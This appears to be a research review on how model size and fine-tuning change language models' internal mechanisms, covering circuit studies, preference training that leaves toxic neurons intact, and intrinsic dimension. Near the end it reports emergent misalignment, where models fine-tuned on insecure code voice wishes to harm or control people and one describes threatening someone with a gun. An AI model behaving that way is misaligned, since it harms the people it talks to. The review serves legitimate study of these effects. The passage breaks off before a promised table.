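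Researchers could apply the same idea to internal mechanisms by looking for binding IDs in the final snapshot of Pythia-410M and in an earlier snapshot of Pythia-1.4B with the same loss. If only the larger model had them, lower loss could not be the explanation. If both had them to the same degree, size would probably matter mainly because it helps a model reach that loss. None of the size comparisons described so far matched models in this way.

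The comparison would work best within one model family. A model's loss depends on the text it predicts and on how it divides that text into tokens, so equal losses from different families may not mean equal skill. Even within a family, two models can have the same average loss while one is better at French and the other at code.

Truth probes failed in LLaMA-2-7B but often worked in Llama-3.1-8B, so models of nearly the same size can differ in their internal representations. This comparison does not show that lower loss was responsible, because training data and design also changed.

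### Repeating the training run

Two training runs with the same model size, data and settings can produce different models if they use different random seeds. The seed is the number that determines a model's starting parameters, and it may also determine the order in which the model sees the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do addition, using 200 seeds at each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test examples had 40.

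At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. For example, if 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common outcome changes even though the success rate rose by only 20 percentage points. With only one run per size, the size at which the jump appears depends partly on luck.

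The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

The researchers also found what looks like a real minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When the researchers varied depth, successful runs first appeared at three layers. It took larger models for most runs to succeed, so one failed run does not show that a model is too small.

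Zhao and colleagues then tested language models. Pretraining one from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random parameters, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the text came from MMLU, some of the 0.5B models scored near 0% because they did not produce valid answers, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5B models all scored around 25% or higher.

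Adding task data had much the same effect as increasing model size. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the text, all 80 of the 0.5B models also reached around 25% or higher. But these models had already learned the format once, so the experiment does not show how much separately pretrained models would vary.

The seed can also determine which mechanism a model learns. In another experiment, small models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules, so they applied neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% by using sentence structure, but some scored 0% by using word order. Someone comparing one model of each size could therefore conclude that larger models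 learn the structural rule or that they learn the word-order rule, depending on the six-layer model's seed.

Trott's study of previous-token heads compared several seeds at each size. Most of the other comparisons used one model per size, so they cannot show how much of the difference between sizes is due to the seed.

### Real thresholds behind a smooth curve

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each skill suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, each either learned or not. "Quantization" refers to these separate units, not to rounding numbers to 8 bits.

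In their account, models learn the most useful skills first. Each token depends on one skill, and the probability that it depends on the k-th most useful one follows a power law:

$p_k = \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$

Here α is positive and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If learning a skill reduces the loss on the tokens that need it from b to a, a model with n skills has an average loss of about

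$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$

As n grows, the loss approaches a, so the remaining loss is $L_n - a$. When α is 1, doubling the number of skills halves the remaining loss. For example, if each skill saves 4 bits on the tokens that need it, the remaining loss is about 0.024 bits per token with 100 skills and about 0.012 with 200.

The 100th skill matters for only about one token in 16,000. When the model learns it, the loss on those tokens drops by 4 bits at once, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002 bits. A plot of average loss would not show the abrupt change.

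Real language models improve much more slowly than in this example. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in the Pythia models. They left out the largest model they examined because it did not fit the trend. At that value of α, doubling the number of skills reduces the remaining loss by only about 6%, and halving the loss takes about 4,000 times as many skills.

If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters can hold about N/C skills. But learning a skill also requires enough training examples, so a model may lack a skill because it was trained on too little data. In that case, a newer model of the same size could learn it from a larger or better dataset.

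Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to compute whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly once they had enough neurons or data, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss followed a smooth power law.

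The evidence from language models is less clear. In Pythia, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that those tokens depend on several skills, but a gradual process would produce much the same pattern. They also point out that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per size.

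"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find the skills in its theory by grouping tokens that affected the parameters of the smallest Pythia model in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the paper puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result supports the theory only weakly.

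The theory also allows mechanisms to appear but not to replace each other, because in it a larger model has all the skills of a smaller one plus some others. This fits the neurons for rare facts that Gurnee and colleagues found only in larger models, but not the Pythia heads that began as induction heads and became function vector heads. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might change what networks learn rather than just add to it.

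### More features than dimensions

Size could also change how a model stores a feature it already has. A residual stream with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another. A model can store more than d features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

Suppose a model represents three features in only two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Activating one feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. If the model sets negative readings to zero, only the active feature's reading remains. But when two features are active at once, each reduces the other's reading to 0.5, so this arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. With a third dimension, all three directions could be at right angles, and the features would no longer interfere with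 each other.

The same applies approximately to thousands of dimensions. If m other features are active at strength 1 in random directions, the typical error in reading one feature is about

$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{m/d}$

If 50 other features are active, all equally strong and pointing in random directions, their typical interference with the reading of one feature is about √(50/d) of that feature's strength, where d is the width of the model's activations. That is about 0.31 in Pythia-70M (d = 512) and about 0.10 in Pythia-12B (d = 5,120). A feature could therefore be present in both models but much easier to isolate in the larger one. Moving the smaller model's activations along the feature's direction would also disturb other features more.

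Less interference between features could explain why different probing methods found more similar truth directions in LLaMA-2-70B than in the 13B model, and why interventions on binding IDs worked better in larger models. In both cases, the larger model might have the same features as the smaller one, rather than a new mechanism.

But larger models don't necessarily have less interference, because they may also represent more features. Pythia-12B has about 170 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M but only ten times the width. If the number of features grew in proportion to parameters, as the quantization model suggests for skills, there would be about 17 times as many features per dimension. Gurnee and colleagues' results are inconclusive, since only some features became less spread out in larger models.

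Superposition depends on width, which is not the same as parameter count. Researchers could test the role of width by training two models with the same number of parameters, one wide and shallow and the other narrow and deep. If the wide model represented truth more cleanly at the same loss, width would be a better explanation than total size.

### Which explanations remain

The table shows how far the evidence rules out three alternatives to size. "Partly" under training means the models were trained on the same text, but some of their settings differed. Lower loss could still explain the result in every case, because none of the studies compared models of different sizes at equal loss.

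| Reported change in larger models | Choice of measure ruled out? | Training differences ruled out? | Random seed ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier features spread to every layer | Partly: their magnitude also rises | No: training settings can prevent them | No |
| Truth directions become more general | Partly: probes and plots agree, but causal results vary by method | No: newer models of similar size have them | No |
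| Binding IDs appear | No: small models may use less consistent labels | Partly | No |
| Function vector heads matter more than induction heads | No: another measure of in-context learning reverses the result | Partly | No |
| Symbol abstraction heads appear | No: the smaller models often failed the task | No: the smaller models are from an older family | No |
| Facts gain dedicated neurons | Partly: probes of many sizes show the trend | Partly | No |
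| One model shares more features across languages | No: the result depends on the feature dictionary | No | No |
| Different models become more alike | Partly: only agreement on nearest neighbours survives correction | No | No |
| Evaluation awareness is clearest in earlier layers | No: the wording of the prompts may explain it | No | No |
| Factual recall moves to the first layer | No: disabling that layer may cause general damage | No | No |
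| Circuits use more heads and layers | No: the count depends on a performance cut-off | Partly | No |
| Previous-token heads grow earlier and stronger | Partly: the score is continuous but covers only attention | Partly | Yes: nine runs per size |

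## What has fine-tuning been seen to do inside small and mid-sized models?

The main studies of what fine-tuning changes inside a language model used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Three of them found that fine-tuning left a model's existing mechanisms largely intact and changed how the model used them. Two later studies found bigger changes, in the connections between components and in which layers perform the computation.

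### One circuit before and after arithmetic training

Training LLaMA-7B on arithmetic makes it better at tracking which object is in which box. Prakash and colleagues gave it prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The original model was right 66% of the time, and two versions trained on arithmetic problems were right 82% of the time. The developers of the first version, Goat-7B, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of parameters and trains only those. Prakash and colleagues made the second, FLoat-7B, by training all the parameters on the same problems.

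They found the circuit in the original model by working backwards from the output. They replaced the activation passing along one connection with the activation from a prompt about other boxes and objects, then measured the effect:

$\text{score} = \frac{p_{patched} - p_{original}}{p_{original}}$

Here p is the probability of the right object. If the replacement lowers it from .6 to .3, the score is −0.5, and the connection matters a great deal. After they dropped heads that added less than 1% to performance, 72 of the model's 1,024 heads remained. They kept all the MLP layers. The circuit has four steps:

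1. Five structure-reader heads collect information where the prompt first mentions "Box F".
2. Twenty position-detector heads bring it to the second mention, in the question.
3. Seven position-transmitter heads bring it to the last token.
4. Forty value-fetcher heads use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word to the output.

The middle steps mostly carry the object's position rather than its name. Suppose a prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The experimenter inserts activations from another prompt, where the question is about the third box. If those activations carry a position, the model should output "cross", the third object in the original prompt. Most of the position-detector and position-transmitter heads produced this result. The position may be an object's place in the list, which would make it similar to a binding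 ID, but Prakash and colleagues had only early evidence for that.

They then ran the same 72 heads in the tuned models, replacing every other head's output with its average. They also found a circuit in Goat-7B from scratch and ran that in all four models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | LLaMA-7B's circuit alone | Goat-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | .66 | .66 | .77 |
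| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | .67 | .65 | .76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | .82 | .73 | .81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | .82 | .72 | .79 |

The original circuit kept 88–97% of the tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. In Goat-7B, the original circuit did better than the whole original model. This is strong evidence that the heads that did the task before arithmetic training still do most of it afterwards.

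Goat-7B's own circuit has 175 heads, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components. That conclusion is less certain, because their method gives no clear point at which to stop adding heads, and they began with 200 candidates for Goat-7B but only 90 for LLaMA-7B. The larger circuit also works in the untuned LLaMA-7B, where it scores .77 against .66 for the full model, so the extra heads could probably help with the task before any arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-7B also has heads outside this circuit that work against the right answer. Training could improve performance partly by weakening those heads.

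### Copying activations from the tuned model into the original

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in LLaMA-7B with those of the same heads in the tuned model. If LLaMA-7B then does better, those outputs contain something that fine-tuning improved.

Replacing the activations of LLaMA-7B's value-fetcher heads with those from the tuned models raised its accuracy from .66 to about .82, which matches the tuned models. Doing the same with the position-transmitter heads also raised accuracy substantially. Since the original model could use the tuned models' activations, the original and tuned models must encode the information in similar ways.

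The first of these results is weaker evidence than it seems of where the improvement lies. Value-fetcher heads come last in the circuit, so their output benefits from every improvement in the earlier steps, and copying it may amount to little more than copying the tuned model's answer. The position-transmitter result is more informative, because LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers still had to find the object. It suggests that fine-tuning improved the information about position. An experimenter could test Goat-7B's value fetchers separately by giving them the position information from LLaMA-7B and checking whether they still find the object more often than LLaMA-7B's do.

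This is a single task, and the original model could already do it fairly well. Nobody trained the models on it directly. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that more tasks and models are needed to show whether such continuity is typical.

### Preference training that leaves toxicity in place

Fine-tuning for safety usually aims to suppress a behaviour. If it reuses existing mechanisms, what happens to the mechanism that produced that behaviour? Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 Medium (about 345 million parameters) before and after training it to produce less toxic text.

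They first looked for toxicity in the original model's MLP layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$

Each neuron adds its value vector v to the residual stream, scaled by g, a fixed function that is large only when the activations x match the neuron's key vector k well. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out 128 value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these promoted insults or obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the activations in the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from .453 to .305.

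They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text more probable than it originally was, or the rejected text less probable. Training on about 6,000 pairs lowered toxicity to .208 and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.3.

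Fine-tuning hardly changed the parameters. The tuned and original versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the model, including in the toxic value vectors. Small changes in many earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less often. Much of the shift came from nearly inactive neurons. In GPT-2 these have slightly negative activations, so moving their value vectors in one direction pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction.

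If the toxic neurons still worked, making them easier to activate should bring the toxic behaviour back. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven of these neurons by ten, and toxicity rose to .458 with no loss in text prediction. This score nearly matches the original, probably by coincidence, since the same change would likely make the untuned model more toxic too. But the result shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text after training.

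This result is harder to generalize because Lee and colleagues generated the toxic training examples by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they had used to find the toxic neurons. The training therefore targeted the direction they went on to examine. People's judgements of real conversations would cover more kinds of toxicity, and training on those could change the model in other ways.

### A thin change over an intact ability

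Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used much smaller models, whose abilities they could control. They trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on artificial strings of letters, and one of its tasks was to count a given letter. In the most informative version, the model had to count a's in 99.9% of the counting examples and b's in 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that mostly or always contained exactly one more b than a.

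The model could solve most of these by counting the a's and adding one, and it seems to have done so. It performed well only on test strings that followed the same pattern. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that stays intact. Three further results support this account when they used a low learning rate:

- Removing 5–15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's.
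- A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's activations.
- With further training, the model relearned to count a's in about 3,000 steps. A model that had originally learned to count b's instead needed 4,500, and a higher learning rate.

When pretraining had included more examples of counting b's, the tuned model relearned to count a's faster still, in 100 to 1,000 steps.

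An unusual prompt could sometimes recover the old ability without more training, which Jain and colleagues compare to a jailbreak. They pretrained a model with three tokens for the counting task, two of which appeared only when the task was to count a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's using the third token. The model could no longer count a's when the prompt used that token, but it could count them perfectly with either of the other two if pretraining had included enough b-counting.

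They also tested models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. With the most effective of three removal methods, 12% of stories still had a twist. After 30 steps of retraining, this rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Nearly all the reported percentages match multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only 16 stories, which makes the early differences uncertain. The fine-tuned models' loss also fell faster, which is better evidence that they had kept the ability to write twists.

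The letter-counting experiment made a shallow change more likely because it offered an easy shortcut. The learning rate also mattered. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at one-tenth or one-hundredth of the pretraining rate. The number of a's was harder to read from some of the models tuned at the higher rate, so those models had changed more.

The wrapper was concentrated in a few neurons, whereas the changes in GPT-2 Medium were spread across many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because preference training usually penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. Neither study tested this explanation by adding or removing the penalty. In both studies, though, the old behaviour was easy to bring back.

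### New connections between the same components

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies found so little change because they used tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem it did badly on, including addition and subtraction, number sequences and least common multiples. They also tested models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

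At each of several points in training, they estimated how much each connection affected the answer and kept the top 5%. They measured how much the resulting circuit changed as

$\Delta = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,C}$

C is the number of connections in the first circuit, c₁ is the number added or removed between the first and second checkpoints, and so on through n steps. If a circuit starts with 1,000 connections and 100 change at each step, Δ is 10%. The same formula works for components.

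During fine-tuning, connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components themselves. Most of the changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by connecting existing components differently.

The gap between the two rates is weak evidence for that conclusion. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so we should expect components to change less than connections whatever fine-tuning does. With a fixed cut-off, a connection can also drop out of the circuit just because others have become slightly stronger.

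Better evidence that the changes matter for learning comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated the fine-tuning with more trainable LoRA parameters in the layers whose connections had changed most. This improved performance by 2.46% on average over standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters.

The circuits found before fine-tuning closely reproduced the original model's performance, but that model usually got the answers wrong, so the circuits could be faithful to that model without being mechanisms for arithmetic. We would expect some rewiring when a model learns a task it could not do before. Whether this counts as replacement depends on what the new connections do. If they send a number that the model already represented to a different head, fine-tuning has reused an old mechanism by redirecting it.

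### Turning a next-token predictor into a diffusion model

The strongest evidence for a change of mechanism comes from unusually drastic fine-tuning. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with the diffusion models that other researchers had made from them, Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B respectively. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with gaps and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides.

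Tigges and colleagues had already studied two of the four tasks, choosing "Mary" over "John" and choosing a later year. A model can do both using only the text before the answer. The third was to fill in a phrase between two pieces of text. The fourth, Countdown, was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so every choice depends on how the expression will end.

For each task and pair, Kong and colleagues used 500 prompts that both models answered correctly. They kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects in each model, then compared the two sets. They also calculated the average layer at which the important work happened:

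$\text{average layer} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$

A_l is the total estimated effect of the connections in layer l. The number of shared connections in this table follows from the overlap scores they report:

| Task | Original model | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "Mary" | Qwen2.5-7B | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Choosing "Mary" | LLaMA-2-7B | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
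| Later year | Qwen2.5-7B | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2-7B | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen2.5-7B | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA-2-7B | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2-7B | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

On the last two tasks, the computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. It moved less on the task with years, and slightly towards later layers on the task with names. Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models kept old mechanisms where they still suited the task and reorganised them where the task required using the whole text.

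The shared connections fit this conclusion less well. The Qwen pair shared more of them on the missing-phrase task, which is supposed to show reorganisation, than on the names task, which is supposed to show preservation. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the shift between layers, which also appeared when Kong and colleagues kept as few as 50 connections.

Some of the connections were tested by disabling them. On the task with names, disabling the shared connections reduced accuracy to 28%, while disabling the same number of others left it at 92%. So even a modest overlap can include the connections that matter most. For Countdown, disabling the early parts of the network that the method identified hurt performance more than disabling random or later parts.

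The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way the models generate text together, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. It also gave every layer access to text that comes later in the passage. When an autoregressive model fills a gap in a passage, its early layers cannot use the text after the gap, however well they are trained. Part of the shift may therefore come from changing which text the layers can use, which most fine-tuning does not do.

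### What separates reuse from replacement

The researchers disagree partly about what counts as the same circuit. Prakash et al. ran the original circuit inside the tuned models and checked whether it still worked, while Wang et al. and Kong et al. mainly compared which connections each circuit contained.

By the second standard, the box-tracking result would look much less like reuse. When heads are counted group by group, LLaMA-7B's circuit has 72, Goat-7B's has 175, and they share 54 of 193 distinct entries, an overlap of 0.28. The Qwen pair had an overlap of 0.29 on the task with years, the highest in the diffusion study. Overlaps of heads and of connections are not strictly comparable, but the box-tracking result shows that the original circuit can still account for most of a fine-tuned model's performance on a task when the overlap is low. Running the original models' connections alone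 inside the diffusion models would show whether the same is true there.

The tasks also differed in how much the models could already do, so the definition doesn't explain everything. LLaMA-7B could track objects before fine-tuning, and GPT-2 Medium only had to produce less of something, but Pythia-1.4B had to learn mathematics that it mostly got wrong. Comparisons within one study are more convincing because they hold more conditions fixed. In the diffusion study, the same conversion moved the computation much further on some tasks than on others. In the letter-counting experiments, the model relied on the shortcut if it had rarely counted b's in pretraining, and learned to count them properly if it had counted them more often.

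It is harder to judge how much the amount of training matters. Converting a model to diffusion takes far more training than the 6,000 pairs used on GPT-2 Medium, but the two cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to tell us much. The letter-counting models changed more at a higher learning rate. The number of trainable parameters seems to matter less, at least for box tracking, because Goat-7B and FLoat-7B ended up with similar circuits though only one was trained with LoRA.

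The evidence behind the general claim that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms comes from these models:

| Study | Model size | Fine-tuning | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | About 3 million, for letter counting | Counting a different letter | Removing neurons, probes, retraining | Reuse, with a thin and removable change |
| Lee and colleagues | About 345 million | Preference training against toxicity | Comparing parameters and activations, rescaling neurons | Reuse: the model bypasses toxic neurons that still work |
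| Wang and colleagues | 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion | Mathematics that the model did badly | Comparing circuits during training | Mostly the same components, with new connections |
| Prakash and colleagues | 7 billion | Arithmetic or conversations | Running one model's circuit in another, swapping activations | Reuse, with improved information about position |
| Kong and colleagues | 7 billion | Conversion to a diffusion model | Comparing the strongest connections, disabling some | Reuse on some tasks, reorganisation on others |

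## Does fine-tuning act differently inside larger models?

Most of the studies that traced circuits before and after fine-tuning examined only one model each, so they cannot show whether size changes the outcome. Direct comparisons across sizes are rare, and they measure simpler things than circuits. Some count how many trainable parameters a model needs to learn a task, and find that larger models tend to need fewer. Others track emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning, in models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, whose internals OpenAI's researchers could examine. Both kinds of evidence suggest, but do not establish, that fine-tuning reuses existing structures in larger models too.

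### How many directions fine-tuning needs

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter independently. For a model with 355 million parameters, that means 355 million directions of movement. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how few would be enough. They picked a small number d of random directions and let training choose only how far to move along each one:

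$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$

θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, z is a list of d trainable numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random transformation that turns those numbers into a change to the whole network. With d = 2, training can only turn two dials, each of which shifts every parameter in an arbitrary way.

The researchers estimated a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which the model reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. In a second version, some of the d numbers set how strongly each layer changes, so training can concentrate on the layers that matter most.

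The table shows results for BERT and RoBERTa, two older families of models that fill gaps in a text rather than continue it. Each Large model has about three times as many parameters as its Base version. The two tasks are MRPC (about 3,700 training examples), where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and QQP (about 363,000 examples), where it judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

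| Model | MRPC, plain | QQP, plain | MRPC, with layer scaling | QQP, with layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 9,295 | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,389 | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 1,389 | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 774 | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large could learn MRPC with 207 numbers, which hold less than a kilobyte of information. The random directions contain no information about paraphrases, so nearly everything the tuned model uses to compare sentences must come from pretraining. This is the main reason to see a low intrinsic dimension as a sign that fine-tuning reuses what the model already learned.

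The 90% target is less demanding than it sounds, though. About two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores around 67%. If full fine-tuning reaches 90%, the target is 81%, which is about 60% of the improvement from 67% to 90%. The rest of the improvement might need many more directions.

### Larger models, or better-trained ones?

Aghajanyan and colleagues repeated the MRPC measurement on published models from eight families and found that intrinsic dimension generally fell as the number of parameters rose. The models also differed in how they were trained. Ideally, the experiment would train one kind of model at many sizes, but that was too expensive.

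The results in "Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" suggest that training matters at least as much as size. BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base are about equally large, but with layer scaling, the intrinsic dimension of QQP is 8,030 for BERT-Base and 896 for RoBERTa-Base. Tripling the size of RoBERTa lowers it only to 774. On MRPC without layer scaling, the intrinsic dimension was higher for the larger BERT model than for the smaller one.

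Aghajanyan et al. trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It kept falling during pretraining, even though the model's size stayed the same. A lower intrinsic dimension may therefore mean that a model has already learned more of what the task requires.

The estimate also depends on how well the restricted training works. In small synthetic experiments, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) found that the number of directions needed for training to succeed can vary with settings such as the learning rate. If larger models are easier to train along random directions, their measured intrinsic dimension will be lower even if the task requires as much change as it does in smaller models.

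### Learning mathematics with 13 parameters

The trend also appears in newer models that generate text. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by training 13 numbers. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Their method changes each weight matrix W as follows:

$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\right)V^{T}$

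U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the existing matrix, the P matrices are fixed and random, and only the numbers v are trainable. Many matrices can share the same v. In the main experiments, training could only recombine the two strongest directions of each matrix. The result is better evidence for reuse than the results from BERT and RoBERTa, because the method cannot add a direction that the matrix did not already use.

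However, the low number depends on reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on worked solutions, 13 parameters gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. They suggest that a model trained on worked solutions also has to learn irrelevant details of wording, whereas a reward for a right answer contains at most one bit of information per attempt. The number of directions therefore depends on the training method as well as the model and the task.

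Morris and colleagues report that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family clearly tend to need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their performance after full fine-tuning. But larger models often start closer to that performance. According to the paper's main table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.7% after full fine-tuning, so it passes the 95% mark without any fine-tuning. Elsewhere, the paper gives its starting score as 76%, which would leave much more room for improvement.

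A fairer comparison is the share of the possible improvement that each model achieves. These shares follow from their average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Parameters trained | Average score | Share of the improvement from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
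| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |

The larger of the two Instruct models still needs fewer trained parameters by this measure. But Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, does no better with 196 parameters than the 3B model does with 16. Two models of the same size can therefore differ more in how many parameters they need than two models of different sizes. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

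They suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They also expect that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks. However, the models in their tables are far smaller, and they tested only mathematics.

### Why few directions do not prove reuse

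The first problem is that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a small change, even when one would be enough. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that standard training stays within a small space of possible changes. A developer who trains every parameter of a frontier model could therefore change it much more than the task requires.

There is also a geometrical reason for caution. Suppose a model has D parameters, and the settings that solve a task form a surface with s dimensions. A random d-dimensional space will typically meet that surface only if

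$d \geq D - s$

Intrinsic dimension measures roughly how many conditions the parameters have to satisfy. In a three-dimensional room, for example, a random line will usually hit a plane, which is defined by one condition, but miss another line, which is defined by two. A larger model may need fewer directions because it has more ways to solve the task. Those solutions could involve different mechanisms, but intrinsic dimension cannot distinguish between them.

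A small change to the parameters can also have a large effect on how a model computes its answer. It could switch the model from one existing circuit to another, or connect components that previously barely interacted, as seems to have happened when Pythia models learned mathematics. Testing this would require tracing the circuits in models tuned with a handful of parameters and comparing them with those in fully tuned models.

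### Emergent misalignment across sizes

A model fine-tuned to do one bad thing can start behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in GPT-4o after training it on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The tuned model sometimes expressed a wish to harm or control people in conversations unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

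Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code depends on model size. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship; after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

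The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one, for two random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

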